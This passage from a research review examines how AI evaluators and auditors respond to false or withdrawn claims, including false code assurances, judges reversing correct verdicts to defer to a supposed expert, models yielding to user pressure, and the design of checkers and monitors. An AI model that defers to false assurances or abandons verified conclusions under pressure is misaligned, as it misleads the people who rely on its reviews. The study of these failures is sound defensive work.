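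None of these experiments had models judge somebody else's work, but the same two errors would affect an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator flags a function because a note says it lacks a check for negative values, and the function also frees the same memory twice. If someone withdraws the note, the evaluator should still flag the function because of the memory error. An evaluator that overcorrects would clear it, just as the models rejected the candidate with the highest score.

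Withdrawing an assurance can cause the opposite error. An evaluator may approve a function because of a report that it passed all its tests. If the report turns out to describe a different function, the evaluator no longer knows the test results, but it has no new evidence of a fault. An evaluator that treats the missing support as evidence against the code would reject a sound function.

| Withdrawn text | Evaluator overcorrects | Evaluator keeps relying on the text |
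|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Clears a faulty item | Condemns a sound item |
| Assurance | Condemns a sound item | Clears a faulty item |

Since these errors go in opposite directions, no single change of threshold can fix an evaluator that overcorrects in both situations.

Many obvious tests would miss overcorrection. A developer might falsely claim that 100 sound functions are faulty, withdraw the claims and check whether the evaluator clears the code. An evaluator that clears everything after a withdrawn accusation would get a perfect score. OLMo-3-7B nearly did so on the SimplePriority cases where the answer should change. The test also needs functions with a real fault other than the alleged one, which the evaluator should still flag. A test of withdrawn assurances needs both faulty functions and sound ones whose soundness is clear from the code.

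An evaluator could also list the grounds for its verdict before any correction. If a claim is later withdrawn, the evaluator would cross out the grounds that depend on it and check whether the rest still support the verdict, as a truth maintenance system does. CUPMem's results suggest that such explicit records can help, but these studies did not test them on evaluators. The method would fail if the withdrawn claim had influenced the other grounds, as when a judge who has read that a source was invented counts an ambiguous sentence as a second mistake.

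## Refuting a false claim instead of withdrawing it

An evaluator that learns only that someone has withdrawn a note still has to work out whether the note was true. If someone has already compared the note with the code, the evaluator can use the result. Liu and Gao, whose fabricated note about line 12 appears at the start of this report, tested several ways of doing this. Their study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

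### True and false notes about the same operation

The functions came in pairs from PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ code. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and a good auditor flags only the vulnerable one. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, so the results do not cover Claude, GPT or Gemini. Nearly all the models ran with reasoning switched off.

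Liu and Gao wrote their own analyzer so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, such as an array access or a division, it lists the conditions that always hold when the program gets there and the things the function does not guarantee. The researchers then audited functions under six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the fix affected
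- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances, which told the model that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked
- false alarms, which usually told the model that a fixed function still lacked the check

The main comparisons are between false notes and true notes about the same operations. Any note draws attention to the code it mentions, so a false assurance could help a model find a flaw just by pointing to the right line. Comparing false notes with no notes would mix this benefit with the harm from the false claim.

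On a vulnerable function, the true notes include a warning about the flaw, and the researchers replaced that warning with the false assurance, so some of the measured harm may come from losing the warning. This effect is probably small, because true notes about the affected operations raised deepseek-chat's detection rate by only 6 percentage points over no notes, a difference that was not significant.

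### Harmful assurances and harmless alarms

False assurances lowered the detection rate by 19 points for both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash, 13 for qwen3.7-max and 11 for deepseek-chat. The changes for the other six configurations were not significant in this set of functions. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy on fixed functions in any of the eleven configurations. For deepseek-flash, one of the few configurations with reasoning, false alarms raised that accuracy from 37% to 55%.

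Because accuracy can hide deference in models that flag most functions, as it did at first for qwen-plus, Liu and Gao also measured how far false notes move verdicts toward their own claim, compared with true notes:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

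P is the share of functions that get the verdict. The first line uses vulnerable functions and the second uses fixed ones. A negative shift means the verdicts moved away from the claim. For example, deepseek-chat flagged about 33% of the fixed functions when given true notes and 21% when given false alarms, so its alarm shift was about −0.12.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, where the mean asymmetry was +0.13. They wrote down a prediction and an analysis plan before testing seven new models. The mean asymmetry for these models was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. They did not share the plan until they had the data, so no outsider can confirm its date.

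If notes only made models more or less likely to flag code, as the cues in Shahriar and colleagues' study seemed to, the two shifts should be similar and the asymmetry close to zero. However, a model that already flags most functions has more room to move toward "safe" than toward "vulnerable", and that difference alone could make the asymmetry positive. But it could not make the alarm shift negative, and that shift averaged −0.06 in the seven new models.

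### Why models check alarms more than assurances

Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm makes the evaluator search, and it usually finds the check, whereas an assurance makes it stop searching. Their pilot study gives some support for this even with true notes. Out of 30 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in 11 when it had the notes for reference, but in only 5 or 6 when it had to work through them as a checklist. Once it had finished the list, it tended to call the function safe.

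The models' written answers also fit this explanation. In the main study, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, though this count probably misses some disputes. The exception was qwen-plus, which disputed 45% of the false assurances and 36% of the false alarms. False assurances hardly affected its accuracy on the same functions.

However, false assurances might simply be harder to refute than false alarms. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check in the code, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no check exists. The researchers tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate call, to compare each claim with the code and quote the lines that showed whether it was true.

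| Claim | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarm | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurance | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True concern | 45% | 31% | 24% |

The model could therefore refute most false assurances when asked, which suggests that it often didn't check them during the audits. Part of the gap may still arise because false claims about vulnerable functions are harder to refute. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

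The difficulty of refuting a claim could also explain why Brown and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. On four of five datasets, a supposed expert's claim that an agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a claim that it had succeeded. The claim of failure said that the agent had left "some of the task's requirements" unmet. A judge has to verify every requirement to refute that, but needs to find only one unmet requirement to refute the claim that the agent met them all. In both studies, the more harmful claim took more work to refute. Brown and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and their fifth dataset showed the reverse pattern.

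A model may also detect a conflict without reporting it. In the study of incomplete records by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23 of the 24 affected answers without objection. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons it could give, it chose that reason for 14 of the 24. The other three judges rarely or never did. For Gemini, at least, the assurance had not always stopped it from looking for conflicts, and the original reply format had hidden those it found.

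### Eight ways to present the notes

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to reduce the harm from false assurances. The table shows how each changed deepseek-chat's detection rate, in percentage points, compared with presenting the same false notes plainly.

| Presentation | First test |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 |
| Remove all assurances, true and false | No effect |
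| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | +18 |
| Print the source line that each note cites | No effect |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | +6 |
| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones as contradicted by the code | +13 |
| Audit without notes, then reconsider with them | +5 |
| Audit without notes, then reconsider with the notes checked and refuted claims shown | +6 |

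The first four tests used the main set of functions and the last four used a separate development set, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

Rewording the assurances seemed to work best. When each line that had begun "holds here" instead began "to verify: the tool reports", the detection rate rose from 64% to 82%, a highly significant gain even after correction for testing several methods. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. False assurances also did less harm there, so there was less to recover, but Liu and Gao conclude that the first result exaggerated the benefit because the prompt had been chosen as the best of several on those same functions.

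For a stricter test, they then compared the remaining methods on the development set, chose the one that showed refuted claims, fixed their hypotheses, and ran the method once on 300 unseen pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). The method corrected 23 verdicts and made 6 correct ones wrong, and accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant.

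Committing to a verdict first had a different benefit. The model audited the function without notes, then received them with an instruction to change its verdict only if a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason. This was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model had all of them. It did little against false assurances, perhaps because a model that missed the flaw at first has no reason to reconsider when a note agrees with it. The last row of the table shows that using both methods together did not combine their benefits.

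Shah and colleagues had more success when they relabeled the incomplete record as an unverified note from an automated tagger. GPT-5.5 then caught all 24 faulty answers, up from 9, and Gemini caught 18, up from 1. But GPT-5.5 also wrongly objected to 10 of 48 sound answers, compared with none when the record looked authoritative and 8 when there was no record. The new label seems to have made the judges ignore the record, including its correct parts, rather than check it.

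### Stating the contradiction

An auditor who sees a refuted claim marked as contradicted learns that the check is missing, whereas withholding the claim leaves the auditor with no information about the check. That may be why showing the claims worked better on the development set, although the researchers did not directly test the difference between the two methods. Learning that the cause was arson similarly helped readers of the warehouse story.

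More surprisingly, printing the source lines without explaining what they showed made no difference, even when the auditor could read "return -1;" right beside the claim that this line checks for negative values. The successful method put each refuted claim under a heading saying that the code contradicted it, but did not show the line that the checker had quoted. By the definitions used here, this correction is closer to a retraction from a trusted checker than to a full refutation, though the auditor could still find the evidence in the code.

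Explaining a correction might help more than only stating it. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model to detect and explain bias in a judge's verdict, then had the judge decide again. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it received only the label "biased" and when it also received the detector's reasoning.

| Source of bias | No help | Label only | Label and reasoning |
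|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer is much longer | 71.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% |
| False claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer | 51.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| Right answer has a negative tone | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.2% |

The reasoning helped more than the label in all three cases. This was clearest in the first case, but that case is also the weakest test. The short answer was always correct, so a detector could help just by favoring short answers. Yang and colleagues found that detectors trained without reasoning learned this shortcut. The second case is closer to a misleading note, and the gain there was only 7 points.

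Liu and Gao's main result has a similar weakness. Every function in the test of false assurances was vulnerable, so an auditor that became suspicious whenever it saw a refuted claim would have scored well without rechecking anything. It is somewhat reassuring that accuracy stayed stable with true notes, but the checker rarely refutes true assurances, so those audits contained few refuted claims. As with withdrawn assurances, a better test would also include sound functions.

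The size of the gain also suggests that the method did more than undo the bias. On the 300 test pairs, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by about 6 points compared with true notes, and showing the refutations raised it by 12. The false assurances may still have had some influence, because the refutations would also help an auditor that had never been misled.

The experiment also does not show that a refutation can correct a verdict the auditor has already given. The checker ran before the audit, and the auditor read each false claim together with a statement that the code contradicted it. An operator who discovers a false note later could run a new audit with the checked notes. The study did not test adding the refutation to the old conversation instead.

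### When the checker is wrong

In the separate check, deepseek-chat confirmed 10% of the false assurances. These would reach the auditor with a statement that a separate step had checked them, which could make them more convincing than before. The opposite error matters too, especially when the original tool is usually right. Suppose an analyzer gives 1,000 assurances, of which 50 are false. At deepseek-chat's rates, the checker would produce these results:

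| | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false assurances | 38 | 5 | 7 |
| 950 true assurances | 19 | 855 | 76 |

It would remove most of the false assurances from the confirmed list, but a third of its refutations would be wrong, so an auditor that trusted every refutation could flag sound code.

The checker was much less reliable with true concerns, wrongly refuting 45% of them. The auditor would then see some genuine warnings under a heading with an instruction not to rely on them. In the final test, qwen-plus detected 5 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions with true notes when it used the method. The drop was not significant, but wrongly refuted concerns could have caused it. Since the auditors already examine alarms themselves, it might be better to check only the assurances, though nobody seems to have tested this.

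A checker can also fail on kinds of error it was not trained to find. Yin and colleagues tried Yang and colleagues' detector on three newer judges and three new kinds of bias. In five of the nine combinations of judge and bias, the judges did worse with the detector's advice than with no help. With formatting bias, for example, Gemma 4 26B's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.6%.

Extra context can also make a checker less accurate. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked models whether a passage supported a single claim taken from a longer answer. When they added the original question and the full answer, the share of claims that the open Japanese model LLM-jp-4 labeled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%. The prompt had told it to use the added text only to work out what words such as pronouns referred to. Three other small open models also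 became much less accurate, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were affected much less. A checker built on a small model should therefore see the claim and the evidence, but not the text that might have misled the evaluator.

Running code avoids some of a model's errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter for reviewers that reject code and propose a fix. The filter runs both versions against the available tests and extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

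The filter's reliability depends on the quality of its tests. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, four of the five models accepted slightly more faulty programs than before. The main results may also be better than a developer could expect, because the filter used the benchmarks' own tests, which the correct programs presumably pass by design. The filter also examines only rejections, so it would not catch approvals based on false assurances.

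Liu and Gao's method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short because it returns only a status and a quotation for each claim. Yang and colleagues' detector took an average of 6.6 seconds and cost about $0.002 per example. Both figures are small for a security audit but could matter for a monitor that must approve each action before an agent takes it.

### Checking the claim or the verdict

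A second call is not enough by itself. Brown and colleagues had a second pass examine each failing verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and overturn any that cited no specific failure. With this check, the supposed expert still overturned 16% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. In the self-critique that Yin and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized a false claim but still called its own verdict unbiased. Both checks examined the verdict, whereas Liu and Gao's checker examined the claim that might have caused it. The tasks and models differ too much to show that this difference explains the results, but it is a reason to ask a checker whether the claim is true before asking whether the verdict is fair.

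A judge may defer to an expert even after checking the facts. A panel of three models reviewed the harmful verdict changes made by the two Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' study. It classified about two-thirds or more of them as cases where the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then reversed itself to agree with the expert. Those judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer. A separate checker might help by telling the judge, before it decides, that the expert was wrong, but the study did not test this.

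Liu and Gao designed their false notes so that anyone could refute them by reading the function. But many misleading claims can't be checked against the material being evaluated. An evaluator can't tell from a summary whether an earlier judge really gave it 2 out of 5, and even proof of the score would not show that the summary deserved it. Similarly, an evaluator that sees only a function can't verify a claim that its callers always supply a positive number. A careful checker would mark that claim "unclear", and the auditor would still have to decide how much to trust it.

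## Removing the misleading text and judging again

An operator who can't tell whether a claim is true can still delete it and have the AI judge again, much as a court retries a case with a new jury after a mistrial.

Shnaidman compared deletion with weaker repairs in all 14 combinations of seven open models and two question sets. A repair counted as a success only if the model's average behavior returned almost exactly to its behavior in a clean conversation. For example, the average probability of the wrong answer had to be within 0.025 of its clean level.

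| Repair | Successes out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Have the user retract the claim | 2 |
| Give a stronger instruction in a system message | 2 |
| Ask the model to verify its answer | 3 |
| Replace the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Replace it with a restatement of the factual task | 12 |
| Delete the pressure completely | 14 |

The last result is nearly true by definition, because a model that reads none of the earlier conversation is in nearly the same position as one that never had that conversation. A more informative test shows how much of the pressure has to be deleted. In five combinations where pressure had large aftereffects, the probability of the wrong answer stayed 0.462 above its clean level after a request to ignore the pressure. Deleting the most forceful message as well reduced the gap to 0.408. The gap was still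 0.278 when only the mildest message remained, and it disappeared only when that message was deleted too.

### Editing the conversation after a model gives in

Shnaidman measured the probabilities that models assigned to multiple-choice options. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) had models write their own answers. A model first had to answer two differently worded versions of a factual question correctly. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer in up to four messages. In one case, Llama 3.2 3B correctly said that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, but the user persuaded it to say Belgrade. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj edited each conversation at the point where the model accepted the false answer.

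The researchers saved the conversation at that point and continued it in several versions, each with a different part of the history. Every version ended with the original question and an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims." The table shows the number of correct answers.

| History kept | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
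| Everything | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
| The question and the model's correct first answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| The question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

Llama's improvement from 16 to 42 was the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The other two models nearly always recovered even when the whole conversation was left in, so deleting the misleading text could improve their results only slightly.

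Llama did worse with its own correct answer in view than with a neutral acknowledgment. The gap may be due to chance, since the similar gap between the correct answer and an empty history was not significant after statistical correction. If it is real, the instruction to disregard prior claims may have caused it, because the only claim left was the correct one. Only 1 of the 14 failures repeated the user's false answer.

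Larger models did not benefit from starting a new conversation. Dutta and colleagues also tested six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters through commercial providers (two sizes each of Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, plus Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8). These models adopted the false answer in only 87 cases, about 10%. They answered 79 of those 87 questions correctly when asked in the same conversation to set aside the user's claims, and 75 when asked in a new conversation. The two requests were worded differently, so the result doesn't show that a new conversation makes answers worse.

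The model had already answered all of these questions correctly twice, so it had a known fact to return to. A judge grading a summary has no such fact, so its earlier grade or someone else's opinion may be harder to set aside.

### Replies and memories that carry the claim

Deleting a claim is not enough if the model has already written something based on it, because that text needs to go too.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows how a fact can outlast the message that contained it. In one example, gpt-4.1-nano can read only the five most recent messages. The user's messages are odd-numbered and the model's replies are even-numbered.

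1. In message 1, the user mentions living in Paris.
2. The model writes reply 4 with message 1 still in view, and the reply reflects where the user lives.
3. When the user sends message 7, the model can see only messages 3 to 7. Message 1 is out of view, but reply 4 is not.
4. The model draws on reply 4, so reply 8 also contains information about the user's location.

Deleting only message 1 would therefore leave its content in the conversation. Ohrimenko's rule is to delete the message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply written with those replies in context, and so on. In this example, that means deleting at least replies 2, 4 and 8. For an evaluator, the rule would remove a false note, the first review that relied on it and any summary of that review. It would not remove people's messages, even though a developer who has read the first review may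 repeat its claims in a follow-up question.

Ohrimenko found similar problems in commercial assistants. ChatGPT repeated a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but still used it, because the fact remained in the chat history. Gemini let the user delete individual messages, but its replies still revealed the deleted content.

Removing a text and everything that depends on it can mean deleting most of what a system has written. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured this in agent memories, which are summaries and facts that a model writes from past conversations. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote memories after each session and could see some of its earlier ones, so each memory depended, directly or indirectly, on an average of 167 original messages. Deleting every memory that depended on any of a randomly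 chosen 1% of the messages removed 74.8% of the memories.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If a memory depends on f messages and each has a probability p of being deleted, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a memory that depends on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that depends on 4 has a 96% chance. Ameur and colleagues therefore had the model write memories from groups of four messages, without showing it any earlier memories. Forgetting 1% of the messages then erased 3.9% of the memories, compared with 64.4% of session summaries of the same conversations.

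A less drastic rule treats a memory as dependent only on the three items in view that it most resembles. In the main experiment, this rule erased 19.4% of the memories but missed some that it should have erased. The researchers had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, such as a new door code, and the topics of 3 were still readable after deletion. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B writing the memories, the topics of 13 out of 71 secrets were still readable. Deleting only the original messages left 67 of those 71 secrets readable, in full or in part, in the larger model's memories, while the strict rule left none.

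The strict rule becomes more practical if the model rewrites the lost memories from the remaining messages. With Qwen2.5-7B, forgetting 1% of the messages lowered a standard score for memory-based answers from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories raised it to 27.9 and required one model call for each affected session.

These experiments measured whether secrets remained readable, not whether they would bias a verdict. Many of the deleted memories probably contained nothing from the forgotten message, but an operator can't easily tell which. Even the strict rule fails if the same false claim also reached the system from a separate source.

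### The evaluator's earlier verdict

An evaluator's first verdict is also text that it wrote with the misleading claim in its context. An earlier run of Dutta and colleagues' experiment suggests how much such an answer can matter. With the full history, Llama 3.2 3B answered only 7 of the 46 questions correctly in that run. The run's counts can't be compared with those in the table above, because the model behaved differently under the two setups.

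When the researchers replaced the user's last message with neutral text but kept the model's false answer, Llama still answered only 9 correctly. When they deleted both the message and the answer, it got 20 right. Deleting all the pressure but keeping the first correct exchange raised this to 23, and starting a new conversation raised it to 42. Removing the user's last message therefore helped very little while the model's false answer stayed in the conversation.

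Even a verdict that nobody has manipulated can change the next one. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that suggested guilt and another that suggested innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or also after the first passage. Polish legal professionals and laypeople had already done the same task. The table shows the average final ratings.

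| | Innocence last, one rating | Innocence last, two ratings | Guilt last, one rating | Guilt last, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last, although the evidence was the same. With a single rating, the difference was 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.23 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 for people. An extra rating halfway through increased these differences to 1.80, 0.60 and 1.77, respectively.

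Models that gave a first rating after reading only evidence of innocence gave a higher final rating than models that had not rated at that point. The first rating was presumably low, so it did not simply pull the final one toward itself. Someone who assumed that it acted as an anchor would correct the final rating in the wrong direction.

Bessis and colleagues also tried instructing the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their rating. None of these instructions removed the effect of order. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by 0.39 points.

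The models had to reply with only a number, so the study doesn't show how they would do if they wrote out their reasoning. It also doesn't show whether the first judgment matters or just the extra question. GPT-5.2's smaller effects suggest that newer models may be less sensitive to both order and earlier ratings. Still, a new verdict is safest in a conversation that doesn't contain the old one. The order of the evidence can affect a verdict even in a clean conversation, so an operator could run close cases in both orders.

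### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners can't choose to forget what they have seen, so some laboratories control what they see and when. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners who had declared a match tended to change their minds when told the match was a known error.

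Machine output can mislead people too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants did two tasks in which they compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. In one task, each match came with a random similarity score, supposedly from the software. In the other, each came with a random detail about the person's past. Participants thought people with high scores or a history of similar crimes looked more like the perpetrator. All of the possible matches were innocent, but 74% of participants identified one of them in the task with scores, and 57% did so in the other task. Some would probably have picked someone without this information, so these percentages don't measure the bias.

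A laboratory can withhold irrelevant details, such as a suspect's criminal record. But as *Biased and Biasing* points out, information that an examiner needs can also cause bias. An examiner has to see a suspect's fingerprint to compare it with one from a crime scene, and the comparison may lead the examiner to find features in a blurred crime-scene print that are not there. This kind of circular reasoning contributed to a well-known error in which the FBI laboratory wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield.

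Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure for such cases called linear sequential unmasking. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the examiner first studies the crime-scene evidence alone and records its distinctive features, then sees the suspect's material. The examiner can revise the first analysis afterward only within limits, and must document any changes.

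An expanded version covers other kinds of expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

Critics argue that context makes examiners more accurate, so withholding it does harm. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modeled forensic decisions mathematically. Irrelevant information, such as photographs of a murder victim, can lead an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence. In Thompson's model, this lower threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The reply is persuasive for irrelevant details, but it doesn't settle how much relevant context an examiner should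 have. These studies also show that context biases examiners, but not that sequential unmasking makes their verdicts more accurate.

Liu and Gao's language-model auditors gave a verdict on the code before they saw any notes, a procedure similar to sequential unmasking. This helped them use true notes but did little against false assurances. Work by Bessis and colleagues points to a further risk, that recording a first judgment may itself change the next one.

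Unlike a human examiner, a language model can be copied. To avoid this problem, an operator can save the first verdict outside the conversation, give the full evidence to a new copy that has not seen that verdict, and compare the two verdicts. None of these studies tested this method.

### Removing only part of the context

Starting over also discards anything useful in the old context. An early alternative was to have a model filter the text first. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) gave Llama 2 70B trivia questions that included a tentative opinion from the user, such as a wrong answer. The model first rewrote the prompt without the opinion, then answered from the rewritten version.

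| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with a request for an unbiased answer | 71.7% |
| Original and rewritten prompts together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| Question that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Rewriting the prompt to remove the opinion recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy when the new prompt replaced the original, but only about 60% when the evaluator could still see the original.

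The rewriting also removed some users' correct suggestions, which had helped the model when it read the original prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar warn that a filter can discard important information by mistake. They also noticed that weaker models sometimes failed to copy long passages in full.

A newer approach keeps the original text and chooses what to show for each question. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, give the example of Mira, who moved from the company Acme to Beryl, which is based in Lyon. If someone asks where Mira works now, the system hides the old job, but it can bring it back for a question about her career. It keeps the fact about Lyon because her job change does not make it out of date. Similarly, an evaluator asked whether a function is safe would not see a withdrawn note, but could see it if asked why an earlier review had approved the function.

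With this method, the model GPT-5.6-Luna answered 93.6% of questions about updated facts correctly. Accuracy fell to 60.3% when the system left outdated facts in view as if they were current, and to 82.1% when the filter had to choose without knowing the question. Even with the full method, accuracy was only 74% on harder questions that combined several updated facts. These tests mostly involved facts that newer ones had replaced, so they are weaker evidence about claims that someone has withdrawn without replacing.

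A model used as the filter can itself be misled, because it has to read the misleading text to decide what to remove. It might keep a persuasive false note or remove the line of code that contradicts the note. Extra context had already made Niwa and colleagues' small fact-checkers less accurate. A fixed rule that removes text according to its source avoids this risk. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, for instance, never receives tool outputs. But such a rule also removes true and useful text from that source.

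Dutta and colleagues showed that a simple rule can fail badly. Whenever a model changed its answer, their system asked the question again in two new conversations, worded differently, and accepted the result if both answers agreed. This eliminated the only 2 cases out of 200 in which a false answer had persisted. In another 200 cases, however, the user's correction was genuine. The models had given the right answer in 163 of these without the system, but they gave it in none with the system, because the new conversations left out the correction.

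Rewriting the misleading text is a possible compromise. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues presented the user's false claim and the model's agreement as unverified quotations. The models repeated the false answer in 13 of 167 cases, compared with 70 when the claim appeared as fact. Nearly all of the improvement came from Llama 3.2 3B, because Qwen 3.5 4B seldom repeated the false answer in either version. The new wording also warned the models about the claim, and that warning may explain much of the improvement.

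### Corrected records as training data

An operator can remove a false claim by deleting it from the model's context, because a conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This no longer works once the model has trained on the claim. That matters if an operator trains a new evaluator on records of past cases, which may contain false notes along with their corrections.

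Labeling the false claims does not make such records safe to train on. In a May 2026 preprint, researchers trained models on documents labeled as false, and the models learned the claims anyway. They called this problem negation neglect. One possible reason is that training teaches a model to predict a document's words, and most of those words still state the claim. An evaluator trained on a record containing "line 12 rejects negative values", followed by a note that this is false, might therefore learn that line 12 rejects negative values.

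It would be safer to remove the false note before training, along with every review and summary that relied on it, and keep only the code and a verdict reached without the note. But an evaluator trained this way would get no practice at resisting false notes. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested training a model on the original, misleading prompts, paired with the answers it gives once the misleading text is filtered out. This could provide that practice by teaching the model to give the better answer even when the misleading text is present. They did not test this.
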